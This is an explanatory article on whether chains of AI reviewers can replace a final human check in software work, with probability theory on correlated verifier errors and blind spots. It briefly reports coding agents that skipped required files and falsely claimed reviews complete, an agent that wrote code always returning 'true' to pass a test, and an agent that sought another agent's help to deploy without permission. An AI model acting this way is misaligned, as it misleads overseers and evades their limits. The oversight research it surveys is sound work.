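# Layered AI verification: can AI systems that check one another replace a final human check?

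## How layered AI checking works and what the dispute is about

Layered AI verification means having AI models check the work of other AI models, often in several rounds, before anyone relies on it. Programmers have taken it furthest. AI agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands as well as answer questions, now write much of their code, and organisations increasingly have agents check it too. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the number as rough. The dispute is about whether enough layers of AI checking make it safe to drop the final human check.

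### One program change and its checkers

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers request refunds from their account page. An engineer describes the feature to an AI agent, which writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others can comment on before it is merged. A second model reviews the pull request and comments that a customer who clicks twice gets refunded twice. A third model tries to reproduce the double refund and reports whether it happens. Then either a person approves the change or the system merges it without human approval.

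The agent that writes the refund code is the generator, and the models that accept, reject or criticise the code are verifiers. A gate is any single accept-or-reject check that the code must pass.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product that sends a team of agents to look for bugs in parallel, then has agents verify the reported bugs to filter out false ones. At launch, it left approval to people. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, describes a longer sequence. The agent that wrote the code runs automated tests, and models from a different company review the result. A lead model then verifies their findings, reruns everything on the final version and decides whether the change is ready. Bronsdon no longer reads the code and steps in only on questions of judgement.

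Checking a reviewer's objections can remove false alarms, but it doesn't find errors the reviewer missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system for checking mathematical solutions, in which one agent proposes as many possible errors as it can and another prevents false alarms by classifying each as not real, minor or substantial. In the shop's case, if the reviewer never noticed the double refund, a model that checks only the reviewer's objections will miss it too. An extra layer can catch the bug only if it examines the refund code itself.

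### Forms of checking

The simplest form is self-review, in which the generator checks its own work in the same session. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) followed ten agents on command-line tasks and found that they attempted a check after 99.53% of complete first attempts. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first attempt and the final answer, but many wrong answers remained. When a check exposed an error, the agents repaired it only about half the time.

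Review in a fresh session uses the same model in a new conversation, without the reasoning that led to the work. The model's training stays the same, and so do any errors that come from it. OpenAI's Codex works roughly this way. Its code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Review by a different model changes the training as well. Elena Kvochko, who runs Trustguard AI, compared it to a newsroom where one agent writes and another edits (reported by Oreskovic, 2026, in *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*). Bronsdon has GPT-6.1 Sol review code from Opus 5.5 because their training differs, while granting that models from different families can still make the same mistake.

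Organisations combine verifiers in two ways. In a verifier chain, several verifiers check the work in sequence, and all of them must accept it before it goes out. In a panel, several verifiers judge the same work and the majority decides, so a panel of five can release a refund feature that two members rejected. The value of a panel depends on how much its members differ. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel, and for five verifiers that always agree, it is one.

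A mechanical check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, applies a fixed rule without relying on a model's judgement. The shop's test might click the refund button twice and count the payments. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check is stronger when it examines the work in another medium. For example, the coding tool Cursor has its agent write interface code, start the program, take a screenshot and compare the picture with what the user wanted. The agent is still reviewing its own work, and a model still judges the picture, but a misplaced button that looks fine in code is obvious on the screen. Meiklejohn ranks this method level with a separate verifier that only rereads the text. The ranking is a practitioner's judgement and isn't based on an experiment comparing the two.

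### False accepts and false rejects

Every gate can accept faulty work or reject correct work. Suppose the shop's agents produce 100 changes in a month, of which 80 are correct and 20 have a bug. If a gate accepts 4 of the 20 faulty changes, its false-accept rate, the share of faulty work it accepts, is 20%. If it also rejects 8 of the 80 correct changes, its false-reject rate, the share of correct work it rejects, is 10%. The shop then releases 76 changes, of which 4, or about 5%, are faulty.

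If the shop adds another gate with the same two rates, and the two gates miss bugs for unrelated reasons, roughly one faulty change gets through instead of four, and the shop loses another seven correct changes. If the gates miss the same bugs, all four faulty changes still get through. Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance and their accuracy would predict, and much of the dispute is about how common they are.

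A blind spot is a kind of error that a verifier, or a whole family of verifiers, almost never catches. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gives a small example. The researchers took six sound evidence files from computer-network tasks and made four copies of each, adding one visible defect to every copy, such as an outdated snapshot. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 6 sound files and all 24 altered ones. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 altered ones. The researchers had written it for exactly those four defects, so the result favours fixed rules for known defects but doesn't show how the models would do on others.

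A high approval rate, on the other hand, is weak evidence of a low false-accept rate. OpenAI's Auto-review uses a separate agent to decide whether a coding agent may act outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it can work freely. In an illustrative count from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), it approved 713 of 720 requests and denied 7. Most such requests are harmless, so a good gate and a useless one would both approve nearly all of them. To distinguish the two, the researchers deliberately built dangerous cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an agent overstepped its task, a false-accept rate of 9.7%.

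Builders choose between the two kinds of failure. For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues wanted comments that maximise this quantity:

$$pS - R - (1-p)F$$

Here p is the chance that the reported bug is real, S the loss avoided by catching it, R the effort of a person looking into it, and F the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, looking into a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if it has at least a 31% chance of being right. Trębacz and colleagues accepted catching somewhat fewer bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a reviewer that raises too many. A clean review from such a tool therefore means that it found nothing it was confident enough to mention.

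### What "a human check" can mean

People who argue about removing the human check often have different jobs in mind.

One form of final human check is for a person to read every output. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* (2025) says that when the company introduced the pull request in 2008, the merge button was disabled until another developer approved the change. The essay also promised that developers would always make the final decision to merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) shows that by September 2026, administrators could let Copilot, the company's AI reviewer, give an approval that counts toward the required number. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files.

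Approving each action is a different job, done while the agent is still working. A person approves or rejects actions such as accessing the internet or deleting a folder, and may never see the finished code. Auto-review replaces this job, and sessions that use it stop for a person roughly 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

A person can also approve a plan before any code exists. Clinton, deputy chief of Anthropic's security team, describes this step in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. His team had the AI company's model, Claude, assess design documents for likely attacks, and later let project teams approve their own launches when Claude rated the risk low. Clinton considers this step less critical than it was, now that agents build a prototype in hours.

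Auditing a sample means closely inspecting only some of the work. At Anthropic, people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward risky code. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for research, with automated checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human evaluation of high-stakes claims. An audit after release can show that a gate's false-accept rate is rising, but it happens too late to keep the refund bug from going live.

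Someone sets the specification at the start by deciding what counts as correct. Reviewing the code can't determine, for example, whether the shop should refund shipping costs. Someone also takes responsibility, which means answering to customers, a court or a regulator for the double refunds, whether or not they saw the code.

A final human check, in the strict sense, is a review of finished work by a person who can stop it, done after all automated checks and before the work takes effect. Reading every output before release qualifies. Approving a plan happens too early to qualify, and auditing released work happens too late. Escalation partly qualifies because the system sends a person only some cases, selected by the system's uncertainty or by the stakes, as Bronsdon's lead model does. These jobs are separate, so a company can drop one and keep the others, and a sound argument against having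 people read every line may not apply to having them set the specification.

### The case for replacement

Justin McCarthy, technology chief of the security-software company StrongDM, holds without qualification that AI checks can replace the final human check. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes the rules he set for a three-person team, which include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team writes specifications, along with scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. Agents write the code, and a model estimates how often the result would satisfy the user.

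The argument starts with the volume of code. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that code review worked for decades because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write faster than anyone reads. Clinton says Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, with Claude writing about 80% of merged code. In the survey Kerner reported, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. If a person must read everything, either the work waits or the reader starts to skim.

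Checking is also often easier than producing. Cook notes in *Automation and Validation* that verifying a solution frequently takes far less computation than finding it, and that some problems come with certificates, short pieces of evidence that make an answer quick to confirm. In code, a reviewer needs to find only one input that breaks the refund page, while the author had to get every case right. When Trębacz and colleagues gave OpenAI's reviewer a small fraction of the generator's computing budget, it still found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. But as the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code, and the test could not measure how well it finds bugs that people haven't already identified.

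Human checks can also fail. Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review was built partly because people approve commands without understanding them, from fatigue or lack of expertise. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who inspected an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A better display made them faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Anthropic reports that an AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login, and that the engineer said afterwards they would not have caught it alone. On this view, a verifier chain should be compared with a tired human reviewer who has many pull requests to check.

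Finally, when gates miss bugs for unrelated reasons, their miss rates multiply, so three gates that each miss 20% of bugs would together miss 0.8%. Adding another gate takes computing time instead of an engineer's time.

### The case against

Critics dispute the assumption that AI checkers miss errors for unrelated reasons. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call using AI to verify AI a tempting shortcut that "manufactures false confidence, as correlated blind spots propagate", and want people to set the intent and verify the result. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) distinguishes external checks from independent ones. A second model's answer is external to the generator, but it is not independent if the same mechanism produces both models' errors. Clinton disagrees about Anthropic's reviewers, saying that agents with separate narrow tasks do not share biases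 and blind spots, but does not measure the overlap.

Models that share no training can also make the same error if they read the same evidence. If the shop's payment manual is wrong, even an excellent verifier that consults it will approve the wrong code. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a system which sees only the verifiers' reports cannot tell whether matching reports are independent or all derive from one source. The reports can also be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had to review in 68% of runs, and in 80% of those runs claimed the review was complete or did not disclose the gap.

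An error in the specification can pass through every layer, because each layer checks the work against that specification. Cook once examined collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness, but the proof held only for objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude, when the software would hardly be needed. Incomplete specifications cause similar problems. If the task is to solve x² = 4, a verifier that substitutes the answer 2 into the equation will confirm it even though −2 is missing. Yin calls this the completeness blind spot. Agents can also supply the faulty standard themselves. McCarthy's team found early on that an agent would pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", so the team moved its scenarios outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, was impressed by the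 method but still asked how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests.

Another worry is that a verifier might side with the agent it checks, especially when both are copies of one model. The evidence from working systems is thin. OpenAI watches for a model learning to game its own checks, but Trębacz and colleagues concede that no clean direct measurement exists. As a proxy, they compare how often authors change their code after a comment. This happens 46% of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% on human ones, which they read as similar effectiveness. In a closer case reported by Clinton, an agent that had no permission to deploy fixes messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative after a model upgrade and asked it to push one. A human review gate caught the attempt. Although the agent sought a way around its limits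 through another agent, the incident doesn't show a verifier knowingly passing bad work.

Better verifiers cannot resolve the objection about accountability. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even perfect AI verification would establish only whether the work is correct, and that high-stakes fields also need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) uses StrongDM as its example and warns that unreviewed code inverts how responsibility for software is assigned, and that regulation is unprepared for this. Supporters of replacing the human check can reply that a person who signs off on work without reading it provides no more accountability. At the panel Oreskovic covered, Gregor Stewart, AI chief at the security company SentinelOne, said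 there can be so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable".

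## Theory: what many checks are worth when errors are independent and when they are shared

Supporters of verifier chains multiply the gates' miss rates, which is correct if the gates miss bugs for unrelated reasons. Probability theory shows fairly exactly how fast reliability grows as gates are added in that case, and how much of that growth is lost when the gates share blind spots.

### Independent gates

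The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds that a change is correct are the probability that it is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so the shop's 80 correct changes and 20 faulty ones give odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a gate accepts correct work with probability β and wrong work with probability α, its false-accept rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds for accepted work are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

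The shop's gate accepts 90% of correct changes and 20% of faulty ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is correct by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds rise from 4 to 18, which matches the 72 correct and 4 faulty changes the shop released.

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, extends this step to a whole chain. The gates have to be independent in a particular sense: for a given wrong change, the fact that one gate accepted it must give no clue about whether the next gate will. Each gate then multiplies the odds by its own ratio Λ = β/α, and after k gates with the same ratio

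$$\log(\text{odds}_k)=\log(\text{odds}_0)+k\log\Lambda$$

Every gate adds the same amount to the log-odds. In Aksu's worked example, a generator is right 55% of the time and each gate accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so Λ is 4. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises to 83.0% after one gate, 95.1% after two, 98.7% after three and 99.92% after five. Another five gates would bring the share that are wrong below one in a million.

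This is also why long chains look attractive for large jobs. Aksu considers a job that splits into 121 parts, all of which must be right. To keep the chance of any error below 1%, each part can fail only about once in 12,000 times, and seven gates per part are enough to achieve that.

With enough gates, any Λ above 1 can reach any target failure rate. A gate with Λ equal to 1 adds nothing, because it accepts right and wrong work equally often. But weak gates require a lot of computation. If each gate accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, reaching a failure rate of one in a thousand from Aksu's starting point takes 57 gates, and only about one correct answer in 400 passes them all. Even in the original example, only a third of correct answers pass five gates, so the system has to keep generating new attempts and uses a few dozen model calls per accepted answer.

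### Juries and unreliable machines

The idea that many fallible judges can add up to a reliable one is much older than AI. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem, which concerns panels. If each member is right with probability p above one half, and the members err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time, five do so 84% of the time, and eleven 92%. If p is below one half, the same argument runs backwards and a large panel is almost certainly wrong. Aksu gives the theorem a numerical form, in which the majority of n members is right with probability at least

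$$1-e^{-2n(p-\frac12)^2}$$

By this formula, voting among solvers that are right 55% of the time needs about 1,400 votes to reach a failure rate of one in a thousand. Aksu concludes that verification takes roughly 100 times less work than voting. Part of that gap arises because the example gives the verifier much better judgement than the voters.

The mathematician John von Neumann faced a similar problem with machines built from parts that sometimes fail. In lectures that appeared in print in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, proposed running three copies of a machine and taking the majority of their outputs. But the component that takes the majority can fail too. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation. If each copy errs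 with probability η and the majority component with probability ε, the final output is wrong with probability

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)$$

Because of the first term, the system can never be more reliable than its last component. Repeating the procedure keeps errors under control only if ε is below one sixth. With components that fail 8% of the time, the error rate settles at about 10%. If ε is above one sixth, the error rate drifts towards 50%.

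In AI checking, the last component turns the verdicts into a decision to release. A short script that counts acceptances almost never fails. A lead model that weighs the reviews and makes its own decision, as in Bronsdon's setup, adds its own error rate, as does a person in that role.

Von Neumann got around the limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of thousands and reading the message from what nearly all of them carry, so no single component decides the result. According to Shannon's summary, 60,000-fold redundancy can turn components that fail once in 200 operations into a unit that fails once in 10²⁰.

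These results assume that parts fail independently. Von Neumann said it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume that failures depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he used the simpler assumption. He also warned that without randomness, errors may grow instead of cancelling out, particularly when a component's output later returns to it. His remedy was to shuffle the wires in each bundle so that a signal wouldn't return to the component it came from. Using models from different companies is a similar attempt to make errors more independent, although the models' training data can't be shuffled once they have been trained.

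### Correlated votes

Han, whose work on chains comes next, cites a 1993 paper by Krishna Ladha as the classic extension of the jury theorem to correlated votes. Aksu derives the effect on a panel from the correlation γ between any two members' being right. In terms of how steady its vote share is, a panel of n members is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes, and it can't exceed 1/γ. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters.

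Whether a large panel still reaches the right answer depends on how often the shared cause pushes its members below 50% accuracy. Suppose that on 90% of the shop's changes each verifier is right 95% of the time. The other 10% depend on a payment manual that contains a mistake, and there each verifier is right only 20% of the time. A single verifier is then right on 87.5% of all changes. A very large panel has an effective number of votes of about two. It gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 90%.

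If each verifier were instead right 60% of the time on the difficult changes, the errors would still be correlated, and the effective number of votes would be about seven. But a large enough panel would get almost everything right, because a majority would favour the right answer on every kind of change. A low effective number of votes therefore shows that extra members do little to reduce the variation in the share of correct votes, but it doesn't by itself show that the panel would keep getting some kind of change wrong however large it became.

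Aksu also proves, more generally, that if several verifiers base their verdicts on the same evidence, no way of combining those verdicts can beat the best decision that the evidence allows.

### Why later gates catch less

Verifier chains have a further problem that panels don't, which Aksu left unsolved. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) offers a first theory of it. Its main step is to give each error its own probability of getting past a gate, instead of giving the gate a single false-accept rate, because some errors are harder to spot than others.

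Suppose that of 100 faulty changes, 75 have plain bugs, which each gate misses 10% of the time, and 25 have subtle bugs, which each gate misses 90% of the time. The first gate misses 30 of the 100 on average, and 22 or 23 of those have subtle bugs. The second gate is as good as the first, but it misses 70% of the faulty changes that reach it because the first gate has already caught most of the plain bugs. The third misses 87%. About 18 faulty changes survive all three gates, while the independence formula would predict fewer than 3.

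This is a survivorship effect, in which each gate lets through the errors most likely to pass the next one. The gates' verdicts on any given error can still be statistically independent, as they are in Han's model. The correlation comes entirely from the same errors being hard for every gate to catch.

For the simplest case, Han assumes that the gates never reject correct work. If p₀ is the share of work that is correct at the start, the share that is correct after k gates is

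$$r_k=\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,E[\alpha^k]}$$

Here E[αᵏ] is the chance that an error passes k gates, averaged over all the generator's errors. If every error has the same α, this formula reduces to the Odds Law. If α varies at all, each added gate contributes less to the log-odds than the one before.

In Han's main example, the work is correct half the time and gates miss 30% of errors on average. Two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The miss rate varies from error to error, following a beta distribution, which is a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

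| Gates | Correct, if errors were independent | Correct, with correlation 0.3 | How far independence understates failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | not at all |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 20 times |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | about 3,000 times |

The two calculations agree on the first gate, so testing one gate can't reveal the difference between them. Multiplying even an accurate miss rate for that gate across layers gives an answer that is off by a factor that grows with every layer. With this correlation, the fifth gate misses 74% of the errors that reach it. Each new gate would cut failures by a factor of 3.3 if errors were independent, but here the number of gates must eventually double to cut failures by a factor of three.

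Ten gates still help in this example, since 98.2% is far better than 76.9%. A second or third gate can help too, but the result is a reason not to use the independence formula to decide that a chain is safe.

The numbers come from formulas and synthetic data, not the records of working verifiers. In one test, Han generated 4,000 artificial errors, fitted the theory to eight verdicts on each, and predicted that 95.4% of work would be correct after five gates. The true figure was 95.3%. The artificial errors followed the kind of distribution the theory assumes, so the test shows that the fitting method works but not that real errors behave the same way. The next section covers measurements of how strongly real models' errors correlate.

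### The blind-spot ceiling

In the table, reliability keeps creeping towards 100% because every error has at least some chance of being caught. A true blind spot removes that chance. Suppose a share s of the generator's errors is invisible to the whole family of verifiers, so that every gate accepts them every time. Han shows that however many gates the chain has, the share of correct work can't exceed

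$$r_\infty=\frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,s}$$

A chain of gates can multiply the starting odds that an output is correct by at most 1/s, where s is the share of errors that every gate misses. If s is 10%, the limit is a factor of ten, however long the chain is. Two independent gates that each accept 30% of errors would multiply the odds by about 11, slightly more than the endless chain could.

With a 10% blind spot, checking can raise work that is correct half the time to at most 90.9% correct. A better generator raises that ceiling. The shop's agents get 80 of every 100 changes right, and the checkers can't see the bugs in 2 of the other 20. The shop therefore releases 82 changes, of which 97.6% are correct. That may be fine for a refund page but unacceptable for a medical device. The blind spot limits the share of errors that AI checking can catch, and whether that is enough depends on the generator's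 accuracy and the stakes.

Han recommends adding no more similar gates once the correlation is high, and spending the money instead on checks that use another model family, another medium, an outside source of evidence or a tool that runs the work. Han doesn't calculate how much this switch would gain, because the theory covers repeated runs of one verifier, or verifiers from a family with common blind spots. A chain of different verifiers needs a more complicated model, in which each verifier has its own false-accept rate for each error. Han leaves that model to later work.

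### When extra gates do harm

So far we have assumed that gates never reject correct work. Real gates do, and they may do so systematically, for instance by rejecting correct code written in an unusual style. Gates then select among correct answers as well as wrong ones, and adding another gate helps only if it rejects a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining correct ones.

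Han keeps the same errors as before and adds gates that accept correct work 67% of the time on average, a rate that again varies from answer to answer. The first gate raises the share of correct work from 50% to 69.0%. That share reaches 77.6% after three gates and peaks at 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. The independence formula would predict almost 100% after twenty gates.

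Adding gates eventually makes the results worse because the verifier becomes more likely to accept the remaining wrong answers than the remaining correct ones. Han's formulas imply that the fifth gate accepts 75% of the correct answers that reach it and 74% of the wrong ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth accepts 76% of the correct answers and 78% of the wrong ones. The chain also loses most correct answers, with only 18% passing the first five gates.

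You cannot predict this from a gate's average quality. In the example, the average gate accepts correct work 2.2 times as often as wrong work, and under the Odds Law any ratio above 1 means that more gates always help. But when errors vary in how easily they pass, such a ratio guarantees only that the first gate helps. With many gates, the result depends on whether the errors that nearly always pass outnumber the correct answers that do.

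Generating a new attempt after each rejection probably does not prevent the loss of reliability. Han suggests that it does, because rejecting a correct answer only delays the system. But if each new attempt comes from the same mix of right and wrong answers, then by Aksu's formula an accepted answer is as likely to be correct on the first attempt as on the fiftieth, so retrying restores the quantity of output without changing the proportion of errors.

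### Generators that can outplay their verifiers

These models assume that the generator's errors don't depend on the gate. Training a generator to pass the gate breaks this assumption, because it rewards any output the verifier accepts, including errors. Aksu therefore replaces the average false-accept rate with the highest rate that any generator could achieve. If a generator can find wrong answers that the verifier accepts as readily as correct ones, Λ falls to 1 and the gate becomes worthless, even if it does well on ordinary errors. A sound proof checker stays effective against such a generator because its rules don't depend on how the proof was found, but a model's judgement has no such guarantee.

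The problem is most serious when the generator is also more capable than its verifiers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a proposal for that case called nested oversight. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply and each extra step adds a chance of failure, whereas each extra gate in a verifier chain adds a chance to catch an error.

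Extra steps can still help by making each gap in ability smaller, but only when the task already favours the overseer. Engels and colleagues rate ability on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If the task favours neither side at equal ability, an overseer 400 points weaker than the evader succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into four 100-point steps raises the success rate to 36% per step, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time. If the task instead favours the overseer by 400 points at equal ability, a single step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, while two 200-point steps both succeed 58% of the time.

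To see which tasks are like that, the researchers had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape detection or mislead a judge. They then estimated how often nested oversight would work across a 400-point gap, using the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7% for judging a debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a flaw that a model had hidden in code, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI escape. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the debate estimate is little better than chance.

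The games are simplified, and the researchers told the evading models to deceive instead of training them to, so the percentages don't carry over to a working company. The calculation also treats the steps as independent. Shared strengths and weaknesses could make the true figure higher. For example, two steps that each succeed half the time both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Correlation can therefore raise the value of nested oversight, which needs every step to succeed. It lowers the value of a chain of gates, because each gate is there to catch what the others miss.

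### Adding a person to the chain

We can use the blind-spot ceiling to estimate the value of a final human check. Suppose half of 1,000 pieces of work are correct, and the AI family cannot detect 10% of the 500 errors. Even with an unlimited number of gates that never reject correct work, the chain releases 500 correct pieces and 50 wrong ones, so 90.9% of the output is correct.

Suppose a person then reviews those 550 pieces and rejects nothing correct. If the person catches half of the remaining errors, 25 errors are left and the share of correct work rises to 95.2%. If the person catches only one in seven, about 43 errors are left and the share is 92.1%. Even this weaker reviewer, who would score poorly on most tests, adds more in this example than any number of further gates from the same family.

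The value of the final human check is the person's catch rate on the errors left after the AI layers have removed the easy ones. Someone working alone might find 80% of all 500 errors, but if the ones they miss include the 50 that the AI family can't detect, they add nothing after the chain. Experiments that measure how well people catch ordinary errors, which a later section describes, can therefore overstate or understate the value of the human check.

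False rejections also affect how accurate the output is. A person's review multiplies the odds that the work is correct by the share of correct work they accept, divided by the share of surviving errors they accept. The reviewer who catches half the errors but also rejects a tenth of the correct work still brings the output to 94.7% correct. The reviewer who catches a seventh of the errors would not make the output more accurate if they also rejected a seventh of the correct work, and the shop would have less to release.

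This arithmetic doesn't require the last check to be human. A test suite or a model with different training that caught 25 of the 50 invisible errors would help as much as the better of the two reviewers. If the shop put such a check before the person, the person would face the 25 invisible errors it missed, and might catch an even lower share of those. In this theory, the reason to include a person is that people may notice things that no available AI check does. That reason weakens as the AI layers become more varied, and disappears if people miss the same errors as the models.

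A system that escalates work to a person only when its verifiers disagree will send none of the 50 invisible errors, because every verifier accepts them. A reviewer who could have caught half of them never sees them. Choosing cases by their stakes, or picking some at random, would put at least a few of these errors in front of the reviewer.

### What it takes to measure a chain

To apply these formulas, an organisation needs to know how its verifiers behave on wrong work. Han argues that verifiers must be tested on the generator's own errors, because a verifier may be excellent at catching planted bugs and still miss the kind its generator tends to make. The 9.7% false-accept rate for OpenAI's Auto-review came from cases that researchers built on purpose, so the rate may be different for errors the generator makes itself.

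Estimating the correlation is fairly easy. The organisation collects wrong answers, runs the verifier twice on each and counts how often it accepts both times. In Han's simulations, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274 when the true correlation was 0.30, and three or more gave almost exactly the right value. Finding the ceiling is much harder. Han compared a world in which every gate always accepts 10% of the errors with one in which every gate accepts those errors 97% of the time. The ceiling is 91% in the first and 100% in the second, but five verdicts per error hardly distinguished the two, and 50 were needed to distinguish them clearly. In practice the second world isn't much better, because removing half of those errors would take 23 more gates.

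All of this requires someone to establish which answers are wrong. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how far another model can do this. They consider an evaluator who wants to know how often a model is right, and who has a few true labels (verdicts known to be correct) and unlimited verdicts from an AI judge. The judge's verdicts may be biased, but the evaluator can correct for this by comparing them with the true labels where both exist and adjusting the rest.

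How much the judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the true ones. In the best case, its verdicts are worth multiplying the number of true labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so the factor is at most two. If an evaluation would need 1,000 true labels without a judge, it still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge produces millions of verdicts. The result applies to right-or-wrong scoring and methods whose estimates are correct on average.

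The limit applies even to a judge that usually agrees with the truth. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a judge approves 95% of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the truth on 90.5% of answers and gets the model's average score exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so they don't reduce the number of labels needed.

In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, the savings were usually below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. With right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge report a degree of confidence improved the savings somewhat.

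This limit applies to measuring a model's accuracy, not to catching individual errors, and it loosens as the judge improves. With the standard correction method, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates can reduce the number of true labels needed by up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many by up to a factor of twenty. The theorem also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Where checking is much easier, as it can be with a test suite or a proof checker, a judge can be far more accurate than the generator and reduce the need for true labels much further. An organisation that uses its newest model to check equally capable models lacks this advantage and has to get at least half of the labels from another source.

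## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistakes

How much a second AI checker helps depends on how often it goes wrong on the same work as the first. Engineers faced the problem of shared mistakes decades before language models, when they tried to make critical software reliable by having several people write the same program independently.

### Programs that people wrote independently

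In N-version programming, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The versions produce answers rather than check them, but the system combines their outputs as it would the verdicts of a panel of verifiers. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and engineers widely assumed that such programs would fail independently.

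In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, evaluate 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove a shared fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

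Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

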